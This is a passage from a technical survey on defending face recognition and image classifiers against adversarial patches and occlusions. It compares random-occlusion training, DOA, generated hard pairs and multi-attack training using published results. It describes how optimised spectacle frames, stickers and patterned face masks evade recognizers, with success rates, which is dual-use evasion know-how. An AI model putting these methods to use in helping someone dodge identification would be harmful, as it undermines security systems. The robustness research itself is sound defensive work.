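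Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, obtained a guarantee for open-set face recognition without using noise. They build the network so that its output never moves farther than its input (it is 1-Lipschitz). If an embedding has length *r* before it is scaled to length 1, a perturbation δ shorter than *r* can turn it by at most arcsin(‖δ‖/*r*), so longer embeddings are harder to turn. Paik and colleagues found that the usual training of face recognizers gives very small certified radii under this constraint, and they propose a training method that enlarges them. Recognition needs no noisy copies of the image, which avoids the extra computation that smoothing requires. 1-Lipschitz networks have been hard to scale up, but *LipNeXt* has scaled them to a billion parameters for classifying everyday objects.

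## Is random occlusion enough, or must an attack choose the training occlusions?

Training on random occlusions prepares a network for large changes to small areas, the kind of change that let spectacle frames get past randomized smoothing. But an attacker can choose the position and appearance of a patch, which are random in this training.

### A ladder of training methods

Designers can leave both choices to chance or let an attack make one or both of them. This gives a ladder of four methods:

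| Method | Place of the patch | Content of the patch | Extra computation per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank patches | Random | One neutral colour | Almost none |
| Random patches | Random | Random pixel values | Almost none |
| Optimised patches in random places | Random | Found by PGD | One gradient per PGD step |
| Optimised patches in chosen places | Found by a search | Found by PGD | One gradient per PGD step, plus the search |

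Training with blank or random patches is random-occlusion training, and the two methods that optimise the patch content are adversarial occlusion training. Other combinations exist, such as Greedy Cutout from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), which chooses where to place the occlusion but keeps its content neutral. It prepares networks for defences that themselves cover parts of the image.

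Random patches began as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reports that filling a rectangle in the training pictures with random values lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 5.17% to 4.31%. Adding random noise to about the same number of pixels raised the error to 6.52%. As more of each test picture was covered, accuracy fell quickly for the ordinary network and slowly for the one trained with erasing, but none of these tests involved an attacker.

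Random placement may be enough to expose a network to harmful occlusions during training. Wu and colleagues, whose ten-person recognizer was defeated by spectacle frames, trained with rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels in pictures of 224 by 224. Each rectangle covers 10% of the picture and can go in 21,875 positions (125 × 175). Suppose 1% of those positions seriously harm recognition. Random placement then hits a harmful one about once in 100 draws, so if training uses each photograph 100 times, it will probably include at least one harmful occlusion of that photograph.

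The rectangle can be filled in far more ways than it can be placed. It holds 15,000 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patterns has more than 36,000 digits. In a random pattern, the effects of the individual values also largely cancel, as they do with faint random noise. By the same rough calculation, a pattern chosen by gradient would shift the score √15,000, or about 122, times as far as a random one. Random training patches will therefore cover some of the places where occlusion does most harm, but they will practically never contain a pattern as harmful as one an attacker would choose.

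The training objectives can be put in order too. Write ℓ(*M*, δ) for the loss when the mask *M* sets the place and δ the content. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M,\delta}\,[\ell(M,\delta)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell(M,\delta)\Big]\ \le\ \max_{M}\,\max_{\delta}\,\ell(M,\delta).$$

Training with random patches lowers the left-hand side. The middle is the loss for optimised patches in random places, and the right-hand side is the loss for optimised patches in chosen places. A network with a low right-hand loss also has a low loss in the other two cases, but a low left-hand loss doesn't guarantee that the middle or right-hand loss is low. In practice, the attack used in training finds only an approximate maximum, so a method that trains on a loss further to the right can still produce a worse network.

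### Random and optimised patches as attacks

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, March 2026) shows how much damage comes from covering part of a picture and how much from the pattern used to cover it. The attacks target systems that look for the same person in pictures from different cameras. Although the title says "facial", the comparison with random patches used whole-body pictures of pedestrians from Market-1501, a collection that shows 1,501 people filmed by six cameras.

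The measure is mean average precision. Each search ranks the gallery by similarity and scores 100% if all pictures of the right person come first. The attackers had full access to one network and then tried the same patches on another.

| Patch | Network under white-box attack | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Optimised | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Optimised to look natural | 5% | 43% |

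In the white-box test, covering part of the picture with a random patch lowered mean average precision by 15 percentage points, and optimising the patch's pattern lowered it to 0.3%. The top result was the right person in 100% of searches without a patch, 98% with the random patch and 0.9% with the optimised one. The optimised patch had to be fairly large to have this effect. When Claudel and colleagues made it three times smaller, mean average precision recovered to 60%.

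Neither network had trained on patches as a defence, so these figures measure the harm patches cause, not the benefit of training. But they show that a network could become completely insensitive to random patches and still recover only the 15 points.

Faces seem to follow the same pattern. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) compared an optimised forehead patch with a rectangle of random noise. The noise had a minimal effect on ArcFace, the network used to compute the optimised patch, and some effect on FaceNet. The strip of the patch just above the eyebrows was critical to the attack, while removing the top, near the hairline, weakened the attack only slightly.

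### Random-occlusion training under white-box attack

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of random-occlusion training on faces. They trained separate recognizers to tell 100 people apart, using ordinary training, Cutout, and their own variant, FCutout. FCutout replaces Cutout's squares with irregular blobs that cover anything from none to all of the picture. They then attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD inside a mask shaped like spectacles, stickers or a respirator.

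Training on occlusions raised accuracy on clean faces from 89.4% with ordinary training to 93.0% with Cutout and 94.1% with FCutout, but it made practically no difference under attack. All three networks scored 0.0% against attacks using spectacles or a respirator, and the best of them scored 0.3% against stickers. When the attack used randomly generated rectangles, accuracy was 14.1% with ordinary training, 13.9% with Cutout and 17.2% with FCutout.

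Liu and colleagues did not run the attack at full strength. They let it change each pixel value inside the mask by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker who can repaint the area freely can make larger changes.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested most of the range from random to attack-chosen training occlusions in a single experiment, though not on faces. They used 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image, and could not cover the central 10 by 10 pixels, so that the object remained visible.

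One network was trained on random patches, and four others were trained on patches optimised with 25 steps of PGD. These four differed only in where the patch was placed. The first had it in the same corner of every picture, and the second had it in a random place. For the other two, a search moved the patch during the optimisation. The full search tested a two-pixel shift in each of the four directions after every step and kept the shift that raised the loss most. The other search needed less computation because it tested only one random direction. Half of each training batch consisted of clean pictures.

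The table shows the percentage of pictures each network got right, without an attack and under a strong attack that optimised both the occlusion's content and its position. Under attack, a picture counts as right only if the network got it right in all 33 attempts.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
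| Random patches | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimised, fixed place | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimised, random place | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimised, cheaper search for place | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Optimised, full search for place | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

On both datasets, the largest gain came from optimising the content of the training occlusions instead of using random content, while still placing them at random. This added 37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 64 on traffic signs. Choosing the location as well added another 18 points on CIFAR-10 but only 6 on traffic signs.

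Training on random patches gave some protection on traffic signs, and more than training on optimised patches that always appeared in the same corner. A network trained on attacks in one place evidently remains open to attacks elsewhere. A face recognizer trained only on patterned spectacles, for example, may therefore remain open to attacks on other parts of the face.

### Short attacks flatter these defences

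Rao and colleagues also varied the length of the attack on CIFAR-10, using patches in random places. The percentages of pictures that three of the networks got right were as follows:

| PGD steps | Ordinary training | Random patches | Optimised patches, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 45.3 | 83.6 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 23.9 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 83.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 81.9 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 62.1 |
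| 1,000 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 42.8 |

Training on random patches raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 3% to 45%, but the benefit was almost gone when the attack ran for 100 steps. The training had made the damaging patterns slower to find without removing them. An evaluator who stopped after ten steps might have recommended random patches as a defence that takes little computation.

The last column is more troubling because the usual check on an attack's length fails there. Doubling the steps from 25 to 50 changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, which would normally suggest that the attack was long enough, but by 1,000 steps accuracy had roughly halved and was still falling. Evaluating networks trained on optimised patches therefore requires much longer attacks than evaluating undefended ones, as well as several restarts. Thirty restarts of 100 steps each reduced accuracy to 67.0%, compared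 with 81.9% for three restarts.

### How an attack chooses the place

Wu and colleagues call their method "defense against occlusion attacks", or DOA. It imitates an attacker who may put one rectangle anywhere on the picture and repaint it freely. Finding the best place and the best content together would take a full PGD run at each of the 21,875 positions, so DOA handles them one after the other:

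1. Take a training photograph and cover part of it with a plain grey rectangle. Run the network and record the loss.
2. Do the same with the rectangle in other positions, and keep the position with the highest loss. This is where hiding the face does most harm.
3. Leave the rectangle there and optimise its pixel values by PGD. They may take any value from black to white.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked photograph, with the right name as its label.
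5. Attack the next batch using the updated network.

In symbols, with $g_M$ for the change that turns the pixels under the mask grey, the attack computes

$$M^{*}=\arg\max_{M}\ \ell\big(S(x+M g_M),y\big),\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S(x+M^{*}\delta),y\big),$$

and training then lowers the loss at $x+M^{*}\delta^{*}$.

Trying every position is still slow, because a single pass through the roughly 3,200 training photographs would take 70 million runs of the network. Trying only every fifth position in each direction would leave 875 positions per photograph.

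A faster version computes the gradient for every pixel once, on the uncovered photograph. The software adds up the size of the gradient inside each possible rectangle, shortlists the *C* rectangles with the largest totals, and tries the grey rectangle only in those positions. With *C* = 10, this takes one gradient computation and ten runs of the network instead of 21,875 runs.

Both shortcuts can miss the worst case. The gradient describes the effect of small changes in pixel values, but a grey rectangle changes them a lot. A grey rectangle and an optimised pattern may also do the most harm in different places, because a pattern can add misleading features as well as hide real ones. Rao and colleagues avoid the second problem by moving the patch while they optimise its content, but their search takes only small steps and can also miss the worst location.

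### What DOA achieved on faces

Wu and colleagues compared DOA with adversarial training on small whole-image perturbations, using the same VGG-Face recognizer for ten celebrities. Against strong versions of the spectacle frames, the networks trained on whole-image perturbations got less than 40% of the photographs right. DOA did far better, although it had trained on rectangles and never on spectacles. (It did not do well against every shape, and face masks in particular defeated it.)

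This comparison can't show whether the attack had to choose where the occlusion went. The two kinds of training also differ in the size of the permitted change and the area it covers, so DOA might have done better only because the content of its occlusions was optimised. Rao and colleagues also object that Wu and colleagues tested DOA against adversarial patches on everyday objects using universal patches, single patterns meant to work on many pictures, which are weaker than patterns computed for each picture.

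The advantage also shrank when Liu and colleagues tried DOA on their 100-person task. The table compares DOA with ordinary and random-occlusion training, again by the percentage of faces recognized when the attacker tries to avoid recognition.

| Training | No attack | Spectacles | Stickers | Random rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| FCutout | 94.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
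| DOA | 80.1 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 30.8 |

DOA was the only one of the three to give real protection, and it worked best against shapes similar to its training rectangles. But it failed on three quarters of the faces with stickers and nearly all the faces with spectacles. It did better when the attacker tried to impersonate someone else, correctly recognizing 29% of faces with spectacles and 64% with stickers.

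Differences between the two tests might explain the gap. Wu and colleagues had about 320 training photographs per person, only ten people to tell apart, and crops with four times as many pixels. Liu and colleagues were also testing DOA as a rival to their own method, and its results may depend on settings such as the size of the rectangle. Still, 100 people is a small number for a face recognizer, and a defence that works for ten people but fails for 100 is unlikely to do better with thousands.

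### Are random places good enough?

Searching for where to place each patch adds computation to training. In *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) therefore asked whether an open-set verification system could learn from optimised patches placed at random.

The first, simple version used real photographs in every pair. In each round, the software picked random masks and ran ten steps of PGD inside them. The attack pushed the embeddings apart for pairs of the same person and pulled them together for pairs of different people. The network learned to withstand the attacks on its training photographs, but it overfitted severely, and its loss on new people got worse.

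Arvinte and colleagues trace the failure to pairs that are too easy to tell apart. Photographs of two different people usually also differ in pose, hair and background, so the network can distinguish them without learning much about the faces. A randomly placed patch seldom hides enough to change that.

Their solution is to make harder pairs with a generator, a network that can combine the identity of one person with the pose, expression and background of another person's photograph. Each training example has four pictures:

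- *x* is a real photograph of Anna.
- *y* is the generator's reconstruction of that photograph.
- *t* is a real photograph of Berta.
- *u* is a generated picture of Anna with Berta's pose, hair and background.

With *F* for the embedding network and *m* for a margin, training minimises

$$\lVert F(x)-F(y)\rVert^2+\max\big\{m-\lVert F(t)-F(u)\rVert^2,\ 0\big\}.$$

The first term pulls the two pictures of Anna together. The second pushes the picture of Berta away from the one in which Anna appears to have taken her place, so only the facial features can separate them. During training, the attack puts optimised patches on the real photographs *x* and *t*, but not on the generated ones. With these pairs, training with patches in random places worked.

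For the final test, Arvinte and colleagues attacked the systems with up to 1,000 steps and five restarts. The spectacles covered 2.6% of the picture. A square patch covered 2.5% and was placed wherever it helped the attacker most. A patch over the eyes covered 10%, and several attackers shared the same pattern. Each score is the chance that the system rates a genuine pair as more similar than an impostor pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

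| Training | No attack | Spectacles | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places, real pairs | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA, shortlist of 4 places | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| DOA, shortlist of 10 places | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Random places, generated pairs | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

The first three rows show the effect of choosing the patch's place, because all three networks trained on real pairs with optimised content. Choosing the place raised the score by 0.13 or more under every attack, and by about 0.3 when the patch covered the eyes. A shortlist of four places gave most of this gain. Place seems to matter more for faces than it did for the traffic signs. One reason may be that faces have a weak spot. The best place for the square patch was mostly around the eyes, where Qiu and colleagues and others had found plain occlusion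 most harmful. A random patch often misses that area.

The last row shows that training can be made hard enough without choosing where to place the occlusion, though the lead over DOA is small for a test on 27 people. Arvinte and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on their own method. Because the network had learned to match photographs with generated reconstructions, the attacker imitated the victim's reconstruction instead of the real photograph. This barely lowered the score under the spectacles attack, from 0.868 to 0.867.

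These scores are all for impersonation, and dodging was much easier. At a 5% false alarm rate, the system with generated pairs caught only 25.2% of dodging attempts, and DOA caught 19.8%. A dodging attacker can move away from a face in many directions, while an impersonator has to move towards one particular person. In Liu and colleagues' results, DOA was also weaker against dodging than against impersonation.

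### Spending a fixed amount of computation

A designer with limited computing time has to divide it between searching for where to put the occlusion and optimising its content. Rao and colleagues repeated their experiment, limiting every method to 50 runs of the network per attack. Random placement could use all 50 to optimise the content, while the faster search left 25 steps for this and the full search only ten.

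On CIFAR-10, the model trained with random placement classified 64.3% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 43.5% for the full search and 37.2% for the search that needs less computation. Random placement also beat the 54.9% that the full search had reached with 25 steps, which take 125 runs. Doubling the steps used on the occlusion's content helped more than choosing its location. On traffic signs, the search that needs less computation did best with 89.6%, ahead of random placement with 80.0% and the full search with 76.8%.

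The comparison somewhat favours random placement because it counts only runs of the network and leaves out gradient computations, which usually take longer. Each step needs one gradient, so random placement used 50 and the full search used ten.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) chooses where to attack training images with almost no extra computation, though its networks detect people and objects in a scene rather than recognize faces. It places a large patch at a random position on each object, divides the patch into 64 squares, and lets the attack change only the 32 squares where the gradient is largest. The attack already computes this gradient, so choosing the squares requires no extra runs.

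Against an optimised patch designed to hide people, this training gave a detection score of 77.6 out of 100, compared with 59.0 when the software picked the 32 squares at random. Both networks had also trained on faint perturbations of the whole image. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3, so optimised patches in random places do not guarantee success either. Li and colleagues allowed the training patches to change pixel values by at most a quarter of the full range, which may have left the network unprepared for stronger patterns.

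They also found that training patches can be too big. Enlarging the patch's edge from 28% to 42% of the object's diagonal raised the score from 78.3 to 80.4, but at 57% it fell to 63.4. They suspect that a patch this large destroys too much of the object for the network to learn anything from the rest. The same limit applies to face recognizers, since nobody can be identified from a picture in which the attack has repainted most of the face.

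Training times on faces are available for only one comparison. Arvinte and colleagues' method took about 11 hours on a single graphics card, and DOA with a shortlist of ten took 25. But the method's generator needed another 14 hours of training beforehand, so the totals are equal unless the designer can reuse the generator. These networks trained on a small set of photographs. Because commercial recognizers train on millions, even using ten PGD steps, which multiplies the computation by roughly eleven, is a serious burden for them.

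Li and colleagues reduce this computation with FreeAT, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the network's weights and the patch, and repeats the same pictures several times so that the patch can develop. Training then takes about as much computation as usual. Computing a stock of patches once and pasting them onto the training pictures would also save time, but the network might learn to ignore only those patterns. *IPG* (2025), which trains object detectors on generated patches, therefore tests them both on patches from the training and on patches from a new attack against the trained detector, since only the new attack measures how the detector would fare against an adaptive attacker.

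### Accuracy on clean faces

Training on patches can reduce clean accuracy less than the whole-image adversarial training that Kang and colleagues tested. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, none of the patch-trained networks lost more than half a point, and most gained slightly. They suggest that pictures with a visible patch are so different from clean ones that learning to handle them does not affect the network's decisions about clean pictures. Li and colleagues' detector also lost less than a point.

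The results on faces conflict. In Liu and colleagues' test, DOA lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points, while random occlusion raised it by four or five. Whole-image adversarial training had lowered the accuracy of Kang and colleagues' recognizers by about as much as DOA did here. In Arvinte and colleagues' verification test, DOA scored 0.967 to 0.972 on clean pairs, but the test had no undefended network for comparison.

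Rao and colleagues kept the patches in their experiment away from the centre of the picture, and accuracy dropped significantly when they did not. In an aligned face crop, the centre contains the eyes and nose, which is where an attacker will want to put the patch. Keeping training patches away from the eyes to protect clean accuracy would leave the most vulnerable area undefended. Rao and colleagues also mixed clean photographs into every batch, which does not create this risk.

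## Does occlusion training protect against attacks it did not include?

DOA trains a network on optimised rectangles placed where they seem to do most harm. It protected Wu and colleagues' recognizer well against spectacle frames, although the recognizer had never trained on them. In Liu and colleagues' larger test, however, DOA worked best against rectangles and hardly at all against spectacles. To find out how far such training carries over, researchers have to attack the same network in several ways. Tong and colleagues built *FACESEC* for this purpose in 2021.

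### Four ways in which attacks can differ

*FACESEC* varies the kind of perturbation, the attacker's goal (dodging or impersonation), the attacker's knowledge, and the number of faces that one pattern has to work on. The attacker may know the target's training photographs, its architecture (the design of the network), both or neither.

The four kinds of perturbation are whole-image PGD, the spectacle frames of Sharif and colleagues, rectangular stickers on the forehead and cheeks, and face masks. The mask attack was new. Cloth is too coarse for a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel, so PGD adjusts a grid of only 16 by 8 colours. The software enlarges each colour to a square of 10 by 10 pixels, then warps the left and right halves of the mask to fit the face. Before warping, the mask measures 160 by 80 pixels and covers about a quarter of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

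An attacker can compute a new pattern for every photograph or look for one that works on a whole batch. For dodging a closed-set system with a batch of *N* photographs, the shared pattern solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\ \ell\big(S(x_i+M\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Each round of the attack improves the pattern on the photograph where it currently does the least harm.

### Success rates without a defence

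The closed-set test used five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Each was trained to distinguish 100 people, using 150 photographs of each person. The test set had one photograph per person, so one percentage point corresponds to one photograph.

Attackers who did not know the architecture computed their patterns on a combination of the other four networks. Those without the training photographs used other photographs of the same 100 people. The table shows the lowest and highest dodging success rates, in percent, across the five networks.

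| Attack | Knows neither | Knows training photographs | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image PGD | 40–87 | 51–92 | 81–100 | 94–100 |
| Spectacle frames | 3–23 | 3–28 | 26–90 | 98–100 |
| Stickers | 0–5 | 1–6 | 8–92 | 94–100 |
| Face masks | 26–30 | 32–42 | 54–83 | 99–100 |

With full knowledge, nearly every attack succeeds. With none, stickers almost never do, and masks work better than frames on every network.

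Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. But their test probably exaggerates the difference, because the attacker's replacement photographs still showed the same people. The networks had also started from publicly available trained versions, so a copy with the right architecture may have shared its starting weights with the target.

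Attackers with no knowledge of the target system fooled open-set systems more often than closed-set ones. Frames succeeded against open-set VGGFace in 79% of cases and open-set FaceNet in 54%, compared with 23% and 13% for the closed-set versions. Masks succeeded against the same open-set systems in 67% and 62% of cases.

Impersonation was harder. Attackers with no knowledge of a closed-set network who used frames, stickers and masks were recognized as the intended person in at most 2% of cases. With full knowledge, they succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases on VGGFace, but in 50% to 73% on the largest ArcFace network.

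Masks were the most effective attack on closed-set systems when one pattern had to work on 20 photographs of different people. They let 56% to 91% of the faces dodge recognition, compared with 2% to 62% for frames and 3% to 21% for whole-image perturbations. Whole-image perturbations transferred better than masks to unknown closed-set networks, but of the three wearable attacks, the mask needed the least tailoring to the network or the wearer.

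### The same attacks after occlusion training

Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set networks with DOA and repeated the dodging attacks with frames, stickers and masks. The mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks.

VGGFace, the network on which Wu and colleagues had developed DOA, recognized more than 70% of faces correctly under frames and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against frames and stickers. Testing only VGGFace with frames, or only FaceNet with masks, would therefore have made the defence look better than it is.

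A hundred test photographs are enough to show that a fall from 100% to 24% is real, but not whether retraining the same network from another random start would give the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The remaining protection may also be smaller than it looks, because the attacks ran for only 200 rounds. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained networks still looked strong after 100 rounds but lost much of their accuracy by 500. However, the attack success rates include ordinary mistakes, which DOA made more common in Liu and colleagues' test, so some of the 24% on FaceNet may have nothing to do with the masks' pattern.

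### Why masks get through

One possible reason is that the mask covers about 25% of the picture, while DOA's training rectangles covered about 10% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They tested how the size of a square patch affects their ten-person recognizer, and the table gives the percentage of faces it identified correctly.

| Area of the patch | Undefended | Whole-image adversarial training | DOA, 100 × 50 rectangles | DOA, 70 × 70 squares |
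|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 28.9 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 | 63.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

DOA still protected against patches one and a half times as large as those in training, but its protection collapsed as patch size rose from 15% to 25%. The mask is near the top of that range. The test also used universal patches, a fairly weak attack, at random positions and angles. Part of the collapse must come from the loss of visible face, which no training can restore. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size would have shown how large that part is.

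The table also shows that training on one kind of attack can make a network more vulnerable to another. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, the network trained on whole-image perturbations got 48% of the faces right, compared with 81% for the undefended network.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The masks were the same size for every network, yet FaceNet resisted them better than it resisted the much smaller frames.

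Another possible reason is that a mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, whatever its pattern. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, measured how much this matters for an ArcFace network without a special defence. Thirty volunteers walked down a corridor past a camera. Without a mask, the system recognized the person in 75% of the video images in which it found a face. This fell to 53% with a plain blue mask, 55% with a mask of random colours and 6% with an optimised pattern on a cloth mask. Covering the face lowered recognition by about 20 percentage points, and optimising the pattern lowered it by almost 50 more. Zolfi and colleagues suggest training on such masks as a defence but did not try it. *FACESEC* has no comparison with plain masks, so it is unknown how much of the damage to the networks retrained with DOA comes from covering alone.

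The texture may matter too. DOA adjusts every pixel separately, so its training patterns would almost never consist of large squares of uniform colour. A network that withstood every pixel pattern in the mask area would also withstand every coloured grid, but training includes only the patterns that PGD finds. Tong and colleagues did not attack the retrained networks with a pixel-by-pixel pattern in the shape of a mask, which would show whether the grid makes a difference.

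The location of the training patches is another possible explanation, also untested. In Arvinte and colleagues' experiments, patches did the most harm around the eyes, so DOA may place few optimised patterns on the chin and cheeks.

None of this explains why VGGFace and FaceNet ended up with opposite weaknesses. They may rely on different features of the face, so that a pattern in a given place disturbs one more than the other. Tong and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, but the two networks had also been trained on different datasets before the retraining. The researchers had a second FaceNet, trained on another dataset, which could have helped separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, but they used it only to study how attacks transfer between open-set systems.

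### What robustness to one set of attacks implies

Suppose a recognizer withstands every perturbation in a set *A*, for example every pattern in any rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels. It then withstands any smaller set *B* that lies inside *A*, because the worst case in *B* can't be worse than the worst case in *A*:

$$\max_{\delta\in B}\ \ell\big(S(x+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in A}\ \ell\big(S(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{if } B\subseteq A.$$

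Robustness to the perturbations in *A* does not guarantee robustness to any others. We could change the same recognizer to give a wrong answer for every picture that no perturbation in *A* can produce. It would be exactly as robust to *A* as before, but every other perturbation would defeat it.

In real networks, some robustness usually carries over to new kinds of attack, as it did from rectangles to frames in VGGFace, but defenders have to measure how much for each one. An adaptive attacker can make the same measurements and choose an attack that works. If frames fail and masks succeed 70% of the time, the attacker will wear a mask, so protection against frames is of little use wherever people are free to wear masks.

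*IPG* shows how small the set *A* can be. The method produces patches that hide objects from a detector. It optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 pictures, saves it, then draws a new sample and continues from the saved patch. This yields 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method takes 49 hours for one. The researchers pasted 50 such patches onto training pictures and mixed the patched pictures with an equal number of clean ones.

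Before the training, the detector missed 62% of the objects that carried a patch. Afterwards, it missed only 16% when the patches came from the stock. But when the researchers ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches made it miss 59%, an improvement of 3 percentage points over the original detector. *IPG* describes the result as a significant improvement in the detector's inherent robustness, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gain against new patches.

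Even the 46 points may be an overestimate. The retrained detector had an accuracy score of 0.755 on pictures with familiar patches but 0.468 on clean ones, although a patch should make an object harder to find. The detector may have learned to treat the patches as a sign of an object, or the test may have reused training pictures. Li and colleagues warn about the first problem and vary the position of their training patches to reduce it.

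Results from spam filtering are more encouraging for new attacks of the same class as those used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on a few ways of disguising text messages and tested it on others. Against new attacks of the same class, the filter did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than one trained on the full range of attacks. The protection was much weaker and more uneven against other classes, especially attacks that change how the characters are encoded.

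### Training on several kinds of attack

The obvious reply is to put more kinds of attack into the training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes two simple ways of doing this. Let $A_1,\dots,A_K$ be the kinds of perturbation. Training can use the worst of them for each picture,

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\ \max_{\delta\in A_k}\ \ell\big(S_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

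or the average over all of them,

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{\delta\in A_k}\ \ell\big(S_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Both require a separate attack of each kind on every picture. With ten PGD steps per attack, training on frames, stickers and masks together would take about 31 gradient computations per weight update, compared with 11 for one kind of attack and one for ordinary training. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) confirms that the computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds. It also found a trade-off, in that networks trained on several kinds of attack did not become competitively robust to more than one of them.

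Training can use less compute by drawing one kind of attack at random for each batch. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes this method and a refinement that more often draws the kinds the network handles worst.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared several of these options on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), using four attacks. Two make small changes to pixel values under an l2 or an l-infinity limit, one warps the picture slightly, and one shifts its colours. The table shows the percentage of pictures each network got right. In the "worst of four" column, a picture counts only if the network got it right under all four attacks.

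| Training | Clean | Average of four | Worst of four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 attack only | 91.2 | 36.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| l2 attack only, with penalty | 89.4 | 54.4 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| One of four, drawn at random | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Average of all four | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| Worst of all four | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| Four in sequence, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

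The network trained on l2 attacks alone withstood 69.7% of them but only 2.1% of the warping attacks. Training on the worst of the four attacks raised the "worst of four" score to 37.4%, but it lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points and took seven times as long. Drawing one attack at random instead gave most of this benefit in about a fifth of the time.

The penalty in the table discourages the network's output scores from moving when an attack changes the picture. Dai and colleagues derive it from a bound on how much worse a new attack can be than a known one. Let $h(x)$ be the scores and $C(x)$ the set of pictures that an attack can make from *x*. With high probability,

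$$L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{known}}\ \le\ \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_{\text{new}}(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_{\text{known}}(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D,$$

where *L* is the average loss under an attack, *c* limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and *D* allows for having only *n* sample pictures. The bound gives no guarantee against unknown attacks, because training can measure only the movement caused by the known one. The hope is that a network that moves less under one attack will also move less under others. That worked well in the table, where the penalty alone did as much for the "worst of four" score as training on all four attacks in random order.

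The method worked less well against a wider range of attacks. Dai and colleagues trained networks on a single attack, with a weaker penalty, and tested them against twelve, including artificial snow, wood grain and a kaleidoscope effect. The share of pictures still classified correctly under all twelve rose from 0.1% to 5.9% with l2 training and from 1.3% to 5.5% with l-infinity training.

A penalty computed with random noise did slightly better, reaching 6.2% and 8.4%, and needs no search for the worst perturbation. In the l-infinity network, this penalty raised accuracy under the warping attack from 6% to 42%, but accuracy under the l-infinity attack fell from 51% to 41%, and clean accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. Random noise can therefore extend adversarial training's protection to other attacks while weakening it against the attack used in training. But in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026),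 a paper on training networks to detect adversarial patches, adding random noise during training did not improve results on patches of unseen designs.

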